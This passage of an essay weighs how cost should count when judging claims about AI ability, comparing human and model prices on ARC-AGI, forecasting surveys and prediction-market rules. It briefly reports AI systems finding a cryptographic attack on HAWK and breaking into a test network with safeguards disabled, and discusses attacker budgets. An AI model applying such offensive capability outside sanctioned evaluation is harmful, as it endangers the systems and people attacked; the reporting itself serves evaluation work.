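Attendance fees explain most of the gap between the $5 and $17 figures. ARC Prize paid each tester $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every puzzle solved. The $17 figure includes the attendance fee, while the earlier $5 figure equals the bonus and so probably left the fee out. ARC Prize had set the fee high enough to get people to attend, but only 70 percent of those who registered came.

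It matters whether the $17 paid for an attempt or for a correct answer. Chollet and colleagues recorded 515 sessions in which people solved 8,277 test grids, or about 16 per session, which is roughly 12 whole puzzles because some puzzles have more than one grid. Dividing the attendance fee by 12 and adding the $5 bonus gives $15 to $18 per solved puzzle, so the $17 looks like the cost of a correct answer, with failures included. If it was the cost of an attempt, and people solve 60 percent of the puzzles, a correct answer cost $28.

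The 60 percent is uncertain too. ARC Prize gives it as the average for its human panel. *ARC-AGI-2* reports that people solved 62 percent of all the grids they tried, 66 percent of those in the puzzles that were kept, and 75 percent when results were averaged by puzzle. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, says it is unclear which set of puzzles the 60 percent covers.

Counting only working time gives a much lower price. Testers spent a median of 2.3 minutes on each grid. Erol and colleagues cite a rate of $15 an hour for online workers who answered short multiple-choice questions. At that rate, 2.3 minutes costs 58 cents. Since 62 percent of attempts succeeded, a correct grid costs just under a dollar.

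The table compares these four human prices with the cost per correct answer of some AI systems on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 per task, according to the forum post. The other systems' costs per correct answer follow from the scores and costs in the previous section.

| System | Cost per correct answer | Person at $1 | Person at $5 | Person at $17 | Person at $28 |
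|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land's solver | $53 | AI costs more | AI costs more | AI costs more | AI costs more |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | $16.10 | AI costs more | AI costs more | AI cheaper | AI cheaper |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.29 | AI costs more | AI costs more | AI cheaper | AI cheaper |
| GPT-5.2, extra high | $3.59 | AI costs more | AI cheaper | AI cheaper | AI cheaper |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | $0.07 | AI cheaper | AI cheaper | AI cheaper | AI cheaper |

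Whether three of the five systems matched the cost of a person depends on which human price the judge picks. The judge could therefore reasonably name any of several dates between December 2025 and July 2026 as the first time AI matched people on cost.

On ARC-AGI-1, o3's low-compute run cost more than a person at all of these prices: seven times as much at $5, twice as much at $17, and a quarter more at $28. But that run used six samples per task, and a single sample of about 56,000 tokens cost $4.47 at the current listed price. To cost less than a person at $5, a single sample would have had to be right 89 percent of the time, which is higher than even the high-compute run managed, but at $17 the threshold falls to 26 percent. o3 scored 75.7 percent by voting over six samples, so a single sample was very probably right more than 26 percent of the time. o3 may therefore have been cheaper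 than ARC Prize's human panel on the day of the announcement, if the panel's price on the harder test is the right one to use.

The formula fits people less well than it fits models, because someone who has failed a puzzle twice will probably fail it again, so another attempt means hiring somebody else. ARC Prize had up to ten people try each puzzle and kept the ones that at least two solved. A puzzle that two out of ten people can solve takes five hires on average, and whoever hired them still has to work out which of the five answers is correct.

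### Schooling, hiring and speed

Wages and token prices both already include some of the cost of learning. Employers pay more for skilled people partly because the skill took years to acquire, and AI companies set prices partly to recover what they spent on training. Machine cost figures tend to omit other costs, such as development work and abandoned runs, but these have human counterparts in recruitment, supervision and people who don't turn up.

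These overheads, like the cost of building a harness, depend heavily on the size of the job. The attendance fee made up about two thirds of what ARC Prize paid per solved puzzle because each tester solved only about a dozen. A person hired for a month of such puzzles would cost much less per puzzle.

The cost of a person also depends on where they work. When Erol and colleagues repeated their estimates with Indian pay rates, the price of an expert answer to a GPQA-Diamond question fell from $58 to between $23 and $29, and the top of the range for an AIME problem fell from $20 to $4.55. The ranking of the models hardly changed, although the smaller models looked slightly better because paying a person to fix their failures cost less. On GPQA-Diamond, o1 cost about 34 cents per correct answer, so on the questions it could solve it was still far cheaper than an expert at Indian pay rates. On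 the ARC puzzles, the gap between human and model costs was much smaller, and a change in pay of that size could reverse which was cheaper.

Speed can be worth paying for. Erol and colleagues point out that voting over samples drawn in parallel can be very effective for a buyer who mainly cares about delay, even though it looks wasteful in dollars. But on ARC-AGI-1, even o3's low-compute run was slower than a person.

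### Should both sides face the same limits?

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem because they often compare minds that work under different limits. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines should distinguish what a system knows from what it shows in a particular test. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object in a puppet show when it floats unsupported, as if surprised, so they know something about gravity. They lack the motor control to show this knowledge when they handle toys, which they drop without seeming to expect them to fall.

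Firestone proposes that researchers can make comparisons between people and machines fair by putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a task suited to it. As an example of the second, he describes image classifiers that confidently give patches of visual noise bizarre-looking labels such as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". People who have to choose from the same short list tend to choose the same labels as the classifier more often than chance. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites the distinction in its recommendations for testing AI, along with work showing that the incidental demands of a task can hide what a model can do.

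Firestone writes mainly about vision and does not discuss money, but a spending limit is clearly the kind of constraint he has in mind. Cutting o3 off after $5 is like judging a baby by its grip if the question is whether o3 can work out the rules at all. If we are asking whether o3 works as people do, his principle points towards similar limits on both sides, but it is hard to say what a similar limit would be. Five dollars buys one sample from o3, or 20 minutes of a worker's time at $15 an hour. That is enough time for about 40 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so equal budgets would not put the two under equal pressure on any one puzzle.

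Firestone accepts that researchers sometimes can't or shouldn't equate conditions for people and machines, and that it is then better to let each work in the way that suits it. That seems right for inference compute. A test of whether a system can do a task at a given cost needs a dollar limit, but such a limit interferes with testing whether the system can do the task at all.

### Work that is expensive for people too

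The ARC puzzles are an unusual case because people find them easy and will solve them for very little money. If a task would take a specialist months, an AI bill of thousands of dollars could be less than the cost of hiring that person.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures. HAWK had been through two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Using this symmetry cuts the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The discovery took around 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for its models.

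At $150 an hour, a rate METR uses for skilled technical work, $100,000 would pay one specialist for 667 hours, or about four months. Whether that is cheaper than Claude depends on the specialist's chance of finding the attack in that time. If the chance was one in ten, the human cost-of-pass was about $1 million. Nobody knows the real figure, because no person had found the attack. An outside cryptographer observes in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics and extended well-known tools, so a person might well have found it eventually. It would therefore be premature to assume a success rate of zero, which would make the human cost infinite and any AI price a bargain.

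"As cheaply as a person" therefore has no settled meaning for a problem that no person has solved. Repeated trials will not settle it later, because a discovery only has to be made once. The $100,000 cost does not support the separate claim that AI could not find such an attack.

Anthropic also shows that checking a result can be expensive. Claude improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, for about the same price as the attack on HAWK. The HAWK attack is easy to verify by running it on a computer. The AES attack is far too slow to run, and the researchers spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to confirm that it was right and to write it up. At $150 an hour, 300 hours would add $45,000, or nearly half the price of the attack. Both prices also cover only searches that succeeded, while the average cost of finding a flaw would include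 searches that found nothing.

In one computer security test, AI models succeeded at a very low cost. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest simulated company network that this British government body has built for testing AI. Both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A person working at that speed for $150 an hour would cost $795. To match the $168 median, that person would have to break in within about 67 minutes.

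The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. These conditions limit what the result shows about attacks on real companies. They matter less for the cost comparison if the human expert gets the same head start and also faces an undefended network.

### At what budget is a person the better buy?

OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same network, so the measured cost-of-pass fell from infinite to $168 within a few months, with no measurement in between at a price a company would have found too high. Cunningham (2026), who works at METR, thinks this is the usual pattern, and writes in *Expenditure on Agents* that AI agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. Agents solve many problems cheaply and then stop making progress, whereas people keep making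 progress as an employer spends more on them.

If that is right, expensive successes like o3's are rare, and whether to credit an AI system will seldom depend on arguments about human-cost parity. Known exceptions include o3 in December 2024, Land's solver, and GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games, all of which were at or near the record when they appeared. The price of matching a record falls quickly, so a system that can do a task may cost more than a person for only a year or so, and a survey of many tasks at one moment would find few such cases. Cunningham puts more weight on the weaker claim that agents' returns diminish faster than people's, because researchers can test it without spending enormous sums.

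METR's records of software tasks support the view that successful agents are usually cheap. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, an analysis of those records on LessWrong, divides the cost of an agent's successful run by the cost of a person doing the same task. This ratio did not rise from one leading model to the next, and it was no higher for long tasks than short ones. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks agents could complete doubled about every three months. The analysis replied to Ord, who had worried that the newest agents were becoming less competitive with people.

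Counting only successful runs somewhat understates the agents' cost. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, the cost-of-pass is twice the cost of a successful run. That would raise the agents' cost from 1/32 to 1/16 of the human cost, which is still very cheap, so the correction does not justify Ord's worry for these tasks.

METR (2026) argues that money is the natural scale for comparing what agents and people spend, and proposes a measure that does not need a single pass-or-fail task. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) plots how much improvement agents and people achieve at each budget and finds the budget where the curves cross. People become a better buy than agents above that budget.

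METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500 and calls very rough. Most of those hours went to ideas that failed, and the estimate rightly includes them. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

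On these figures, the best agent is the better choice for someone with $1,000 to spend, but someone with $10,000 would do better to hire a person. Whether AI can do this kind of work as cheaply as a person depends on how much improvement the buyer wants. At $2,500 per percentage point, the best agent stayed ahead of a person only for about the first 1.3 percent of improvement. The agents started from code that people had already optimised heavily, which probably left few easy gains, and stronger models have come out since.

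### When the cheaper alternative is a program

The cheapest alternative to an AI model is sometimes another program rather than a person. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested an early version of o1 on problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. It solved 97.8 percent of 600 small problems, at about $42 per hundred problems, or 43 cents per correct plan. A worker paid $15 an hour would have to solve each problem in under two minutes to match that. Fast Downward, a free planning program of a type much older than language models, solved all 600 in about a quarter of a second each, at practically no cost.

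The program's plans are also guaranteed to be correct if the rules it receives are correct, because it derives the plans from those rules. In contrast, o1 sometimes produced a confident plan for a problem that had no solution. When the researchers replaced the familiar words for blocks and moves with misleading ones, o1's score fell to 52.8 percent, while the program was unaffected.

All this is a good reason not to use o1 for stacking blocks, but a weaker reason to deny that it can plan. The program's low price is not evidence about o1's ability, and someone first has to translate each problem into a formal language that the program can read. The unreliability is a more serious objection, but later models have reduced it. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used a different set of problems, drawn from a planning competition.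 GPT-5 solved about as many of them as LAMA, a strong conventional planner, though it still did worse when the names were scrambled.

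## When should cost count in deciding that a claim was wrong?

People who write survey questions or set up bets about AI have to decide in advance whether an expensive success will count. They have chosen different rules, sometimes within the same questionnaire.

### Two standards in one survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would reach various milestones, including 39 tasks such as folding laundry. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it within a year if it chose to. This definition limits development time but not the price of running the finished system. o3's high-compute run would have counted as feasible, since a well-resourced laboratory did it.

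The same questionnaire sets a stricter standard for "high-level machine intelligence", which requires unaided machines to accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". The machines don't have to be in use, because the question is about feasibility, not adoption. But a single task that AI did better than human workers at twice the price would be enough to delay the milestone.

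The cost condition goes back to the first survey in the series, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which explains that AI would have profound social consequences if machines could do all tasks more cost-effectively than people. Other surveys leave cost out. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that can do all or almost all the tasks people can do now, and the questionnaire in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) asked about machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person.

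The cost condition may have made little difference to the answers. Researchers surveyed in 2019 without it gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2060, and those Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2022 with it gave the same year. This is weak evidence, because the two surveys differed in other ways. But wording clearly matters a lot to respondents. In 2023 they gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and the same chance of machines automating every occupation by 2116, although both questions required the machines to be cheaper than people. It would be risky to infer respondents' views on prices from any of these dates.

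### A limit set as a share of the compute budget

In *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the fast AI progress scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) include a compute limit in their definition of a milestone called the superhuman coder. By their definition, a company has a superhuman coder if 5 percent of its compute budget can run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

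This condition is demanding. If a company had 1,000 engineers and a computing budget of $10 billion a year (both figures are invented), it would have to run 30,000 agents for $500 million, and they would have to do as much coding as 900,000 of its best engineers. A year of one engineer's work would then cost about $560. Lifland and Jurkovic also describe the condition as doing tasks "30x faster and 30x cheaper", but in this example the work is hundreds of times cheaper than any likely salary. Since the limit is a share of the company's budget, a company could also meet it by buying more computers, even if AI got no cheaper or better.

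The condition still added only a few months to the forecast. In one of their two forecasting models, cost and speed together delayed the milestone by a median of four months, with an 80 percent interval from two weeks to two and a half years. In the other, the forecasters' median delays ranged from 6 to 13.5 months. The delays are short because AI models were already doing METR's test tasks for much less than it would cost to pay people.

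### Why 128 attempts counted and five did not

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the best AI scores at the end of 2025. Under the survey's rules, a system could spend no more on compute than a person would be paid to do the same task equally well. Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts, reproduces this rule in its question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

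Another rule barred unfair advantages over the people who had taken the same test. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, the organisers counted a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 attempts at each problem and a scoring program kept the best. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* explains that they accepted this because the people who tried RE-Bench could also see their scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the organisers refused to count o3's 71.7 percent because it was the best of five attempts. Hidden tests picked that attempt, and a software engineer fixing a real bug doesn't have those tests.

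Claude's run was also slightly under the wage limit. It scored 0.61 for about $1,300, while the median person scored 0.66 in eight hours for about $1,500.

The wage rule worked less well for o3's result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. o3 scored 24 percent, up from a previous best of 2 percent. The organisers had to estimate what o3 and a mathematician would each cost, and they listed the score as "unconfirmed given uncertainty over cost". Within a year the uncertainty hardly mattered. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a final score of 40.7 percent, almost exactly the median forecast of 40. The same review lists 71.7 percent as the starting SWE-bench score for later forecasters, although the organisers had refused to count it.

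Traders on the FrontierMath market had a similar argument about a score of 32 percent that OpenAI reported from its own setup. One compared it to taking the SAT, an American school exam, ten times with no time limit and throwing out the nine worst scores. Another replied that long thinking and many attempts are fine if the system has no access to the right answer. The survey's rules fit the second view, as long as the system costs no more than a mathematician.

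### Bets on ARC-AGI that a compute limit decided

Ryan Greenblatt set up a Manifold market on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, because he wanted a version that allowed closed models, which the prize excluded. He said he would apply a limit roughly in line with ARC Prize's $10,000, but warned that it was unclear how this should work for private models with no known price.

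o3 was such a model. Its high-compute run scored 91.5 percent on the public puzzles in December 2024, yet the market's answer for 1 January 2025 was "no" because of the cost. The low-compute run was within the limit at ARC Prize's price but scored 82.8 percent, just over two points short. One trader who had bet on "yes" regretted trading before reading the fine print.

Greenblatt's rule was vague, but it gave a clear answer here even without the missing price. The high-compute run used 9.5 billion tokens, so it would have met the limit only if tokens cost about $1 per million or less, and ARC Prize's lowest estimate was around $60 per million.

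The difference was even clearer in a later market, Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?*, which resolved "no" on 5 December 2025 after an entry under the prize's compute limit won with 24 percent. By then Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness had scored 54 percent on the same test for $31 per task. A trader had asked beforehand whether the market was about any laboratory "under ANY conditions", and another had explained that only open-source entries within about $50 of compute would count. A prediction that AI would reach 50 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 could therefore be right or wrong depending on whether the prize's limits applied to it.

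Stating the limit in tokens avoids arguments about price, but the writer still has to get the numbers right. Manifold's *Before 2028, will any AI model achieve the same or greater benchmarks* allows an average of 1 million reasoning tokens per question for matching o3's best scores. Its description gives o3's usage as 5.7 billion tokens per ARC task, but that was the total for 100 tasks. The market therefore requires a 57-fold cut in tokens on ARC-AGI, not the 5,700-fold cut the description implies. o3's low-compute run used 335,000 tokens per puzzle, which was already within the limit, but it didn't reach the required score.

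Cost can also count only as a tiebreaker, as cost per task does in Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*.

### The case for ignoring cost

These questions had written rules, but most claims that AI cannot do something have none. The simplest argument for ignoring cost is that the speaker set no limit on it. "Language models cannot solve these puzzles" covers expensive runs as well as cheap ones. If the speaker can add "at a sensible price" after an expensive success, he can do the same after the next one, and only a cheap success could ever prove him wrong.

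People often leave out limits that everyone present understands, such as cost in a conversation about replacing staff, but this common defence of a claim works only if the limit was clear at the time. It also matters how the speaker argued for the claim. If he took failed attempts that cost a few cents as proof that language models lack some ability, he was treating cost as irrelevant, so he can't object to it when a model succeeds.

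The other argument is that costs fall, so an expensive success is an early sign of a cheap one. ARC Prize took this view of o3 on the day it was announced and told readers to plan for such abilities to become competitive with human work "within a fairly short timeline", which turned out to be correct.

Defenders of a cost condition can answer that a claim about price refers to prices when it was made, so a later price cut doesn't make it wrong. The rate at which prices fall also varies too much to rely on for any one task.

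### The case for counting it

If cost never counts, nearly every claim that AI cannot do a checkable task looks false before anyone runs a test, because even a blind search would eventually find the answer. On this argument, a sceptic who says that AI cannot prove a theorem must mean that it cannot do so within some budget.

Like the lookup table that passes the Turing test, this shows only that "unlimited" can't mean infinite, not that the limit should be anywhere near a human wage. At budgets that people can actually assemble, search still leaves many problems unsolved. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled every model run on FrontierMath that Epoch had seen. In October 2025 the best single run had solved 29 percent of the problems, and all the runs together had solved 57 percent. The pooled figure is generous, because the answer key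 picked out the successes, but 43 percent of the problems remained unsolved. "No existing model can solve this problem at any price" was a substantial claim about those problems, and later models could still refute it.

A better argument for counting cost is that many claims are plainly about useful work. Scientific American reports on a system that worked on ten mathematics problems and consulted a "council" of several companies' models when it got stuck. It got the best score in the test, six or seven out of ten, but it sometimes spent almost $1,000 and still gave a wrong answer. The mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid worried about grant proposals with large budgets for tokens, and called this "an economic question" about research funding and productivity.

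Cost counts if the claim is read as an economic one, but it need not favour the sceptic. Even if every problem had cost $1,000, a correct answer would have cost about $1,500 at a success rate of 65 percent. At $150 an hour, that pays for ten hours of a specialist's time, which may not be enough to solve a hard problem. Somebody also has to find out which answers are wrong, and for mathematics without a formal proof, checking may cost more than generating the answers. Anyone who insists on the economic reading also has to accept the result when the price falls, and can't then object that the machine only searches unless they said so at the start.

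There are stronger arguments for ignoring cost when a claim is about what a kind of system can do, and for counting it when the claim is about whether to use such a system. Neither side has a good case for applying one rule to both kinds of claim.

### Jobs and attacks need different limits

Someone forecasting employment should compare what an AI system costs, including the cost of checking its work, with what it costs to have a person do the same job. A system that does a bookkeeper's job for ten times a bookkeeper's pay will not replace many bookkeepers. Reliability matters too, because mistakes also cost the employer money.

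Someone assessing whether a well-funded group could cause harm needs to know what AI can do on that group's budget. Claude's attack on the HAWK signature scheme cost about $100,000, and a human cryptographer might have found it for less or for much more. Many governments and some criminal groups can afford $100,000, so anyone deciding whether to rely on HAWK doesn't need to know how that compares with the human price, unless those groups could also hire the cryptographer.

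Attackers can put up with failure rates that would ruin a business. Suppose an attempt costs $5,000 and works one time in twenty. A success costs $100,000 on average, and if nobody notices the 19 failures, the attacker has lost only money. An evaluator who gives a model one $5,000 attempt has a 95 percent chance of seeing it fail, but would be wrong to conclude that a group with $1 million couldn't succeed. That group could make 200 attempts and, if they are independent, would almost certainly succeed at least once.

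A researcher testing a theory of how language models work has less interest in either budget, and will usually want the unlimited-cost reading.

### A procedure for judging a past claim

Most disputes are about claims someone has already made, so the judge has to work out the claim's purpose rather than choose it. The following steps keep the judge's own views about AI from determining the verdict.

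1. Write down the exact words, the date and the test. The test matters because organisers change it. Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* promised to keep the 85 percent threshold whatever ARC Prize did, but ARC Prize then moved the competition to harder puzzles, and a trader complained that this was unfair to people who had worked on the old ones. Rules about cost can move too. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* allows for changes to its selection criteria at any time, so a bet "under ARC Prize's rules" should say which version.

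2. Choose the reading that the speaker's reasons support. An argument about wages supports a human-cost reading, and an argument about how models work supports an unlimited-cost or method reading. A judge who knows only the sentence, and not the reasons, should not guess.

3. Apply only those limits that the speaker stated or clearly implied before the result. A published contest rule is enough for a claim about winning that contest. In 2024 ARC Prize enforced compute limits on prize entries, so "nobody will win the prize" carried a limit, but "language models cannot do these puzzles" did not, even if both appeared in the same article.

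4. Require the system to select its own answer. It may vote, run tests or ask another model, as long as it does not use the answer key. The exception is a task where people get the same feedback, as they do on RE-Bench.

5. Record the cost, how someone calculated it, and the first date on which a system met each threshold. If the price is an estimate, work out whether another reasonable price would change the verdict. In Greenblatt's market it would not have.

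6. If two readings remain plausible, give a verdict on each. "Wrong about ability in 2024, right about price until 2026" is more useful than a single verdict that hides the disagreement.

The second step requires the most judgement. In his interview with Patel, Chollet said he would change his mind if models could adapt to novelty and "pick up new skills efficiently". He meant efficiency in learning rather than a limit on cost, since he went on to describe intelligence as mastering any skill "using very little data". The "brute force attempt" he hoped ARC-AGI would resist was training on similar puzzles, not long or repeated runs.

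### The procedure applied to one claim

Suppose that in June 2024 someone said, "Systems built on language models cannot reach 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1," and gave no reasons. The phrase "systems built on language models" includes systems that use harnesses, repeated sampling and voting. The table uses the 100 semi-private puzzles, allows two answers for each, and compares people and machines by cost per correct answer. Dates marked "by" are the latest possible dates, because an earlier system may have met the same threshold.

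| Reading | Threshold first met | Evidence | Verdict | Does it depend on a disputed price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited cost | 20 December 2024 | o3, high-compute run, 87.5% | Wrong | No |
| Budget of $1 million for the run | 20 December 2024, or by December 2025 | o3 at $342,000 or $456,000, but $3.4 million at o1-pro's price | Wrong, but the date is uncertain | Yes, o3's price |
| Budget of $10,000 for the run | By December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 90.5%, about $1,160 | Not refuted in 2024; wrong for later systems | No |
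| Budget of $25 for the run | By July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 89.0%, about $2 | Not refuted in 2024; wrong for later systems | No |
| Human cost, at $17 per correct answer | By December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, $12.86 | Not refuted in 2024; wrong for later systems | Yes, the price of a person |
| Human cost, at $5 | By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, $2.02 | Not refuted in 2024; wrong for later systems | Yes, the price of a person |
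| Human cost, at $1 | By July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, 2 cents | Not refuted in 2024; wrong for later systems | Yes, the price of a person |
| Method | No date | Scores alone cannot decide it | Open | No |

The $25 budget is what the Kaggle machine was worth in 2024. It reflects only the machine's dollar value, since DeepSeek's model did not run offline on that machine. The $1 million budget represents what a well-funded group could spend and has no basis in the original claim.

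If the speaker had given reasons like Chollet's, the unlimited-cost verdict would be the main one, and the claim was wrong within about six months. If the speaker had been advising a company on whether to replace its puzzle solvers, the human-cost rows would apply, and the advice was good for at least a year at a human price of $5, unless some cheaper system passed the threshold before the ones in the table. If the speaker gave no reasons, the sixth step applies, and the judge should report that the claim was false as a statement about ability from December 2024 and became false as a statement about price at some point in the following 19 months.

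The disputed prices change dates in this table but not the final verdict, partly because the threshold is 85 percent. For a claim about scoring 75 percent for under $10,000, the December 2024 verdict would have depended on which of ARC Prize's prices for o3 the judge used.

Small differences in score can matter as much as price. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had scored 84.7 percent for about $17 in total, which was within the $25 budget but 0.3 points below the threshold. On 100 puzzles that gap is well within chance, so the July date in the $25 row could easily have been five months earlier. Capped systems had been fairly close even in 2024. When ARC Prize announced the o3 result, it also reported that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81 percent on the private puzzles, although combining many entries takes more compute than any single entry was allowed.

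Scores alone are not enough to settle the method row. For the 2026 models, a tester would have to collect the rules the models state, as Mitchell's group did with o3, and then apply those rules to new puzzles where the intended rule and a likely shortcut give different grids.
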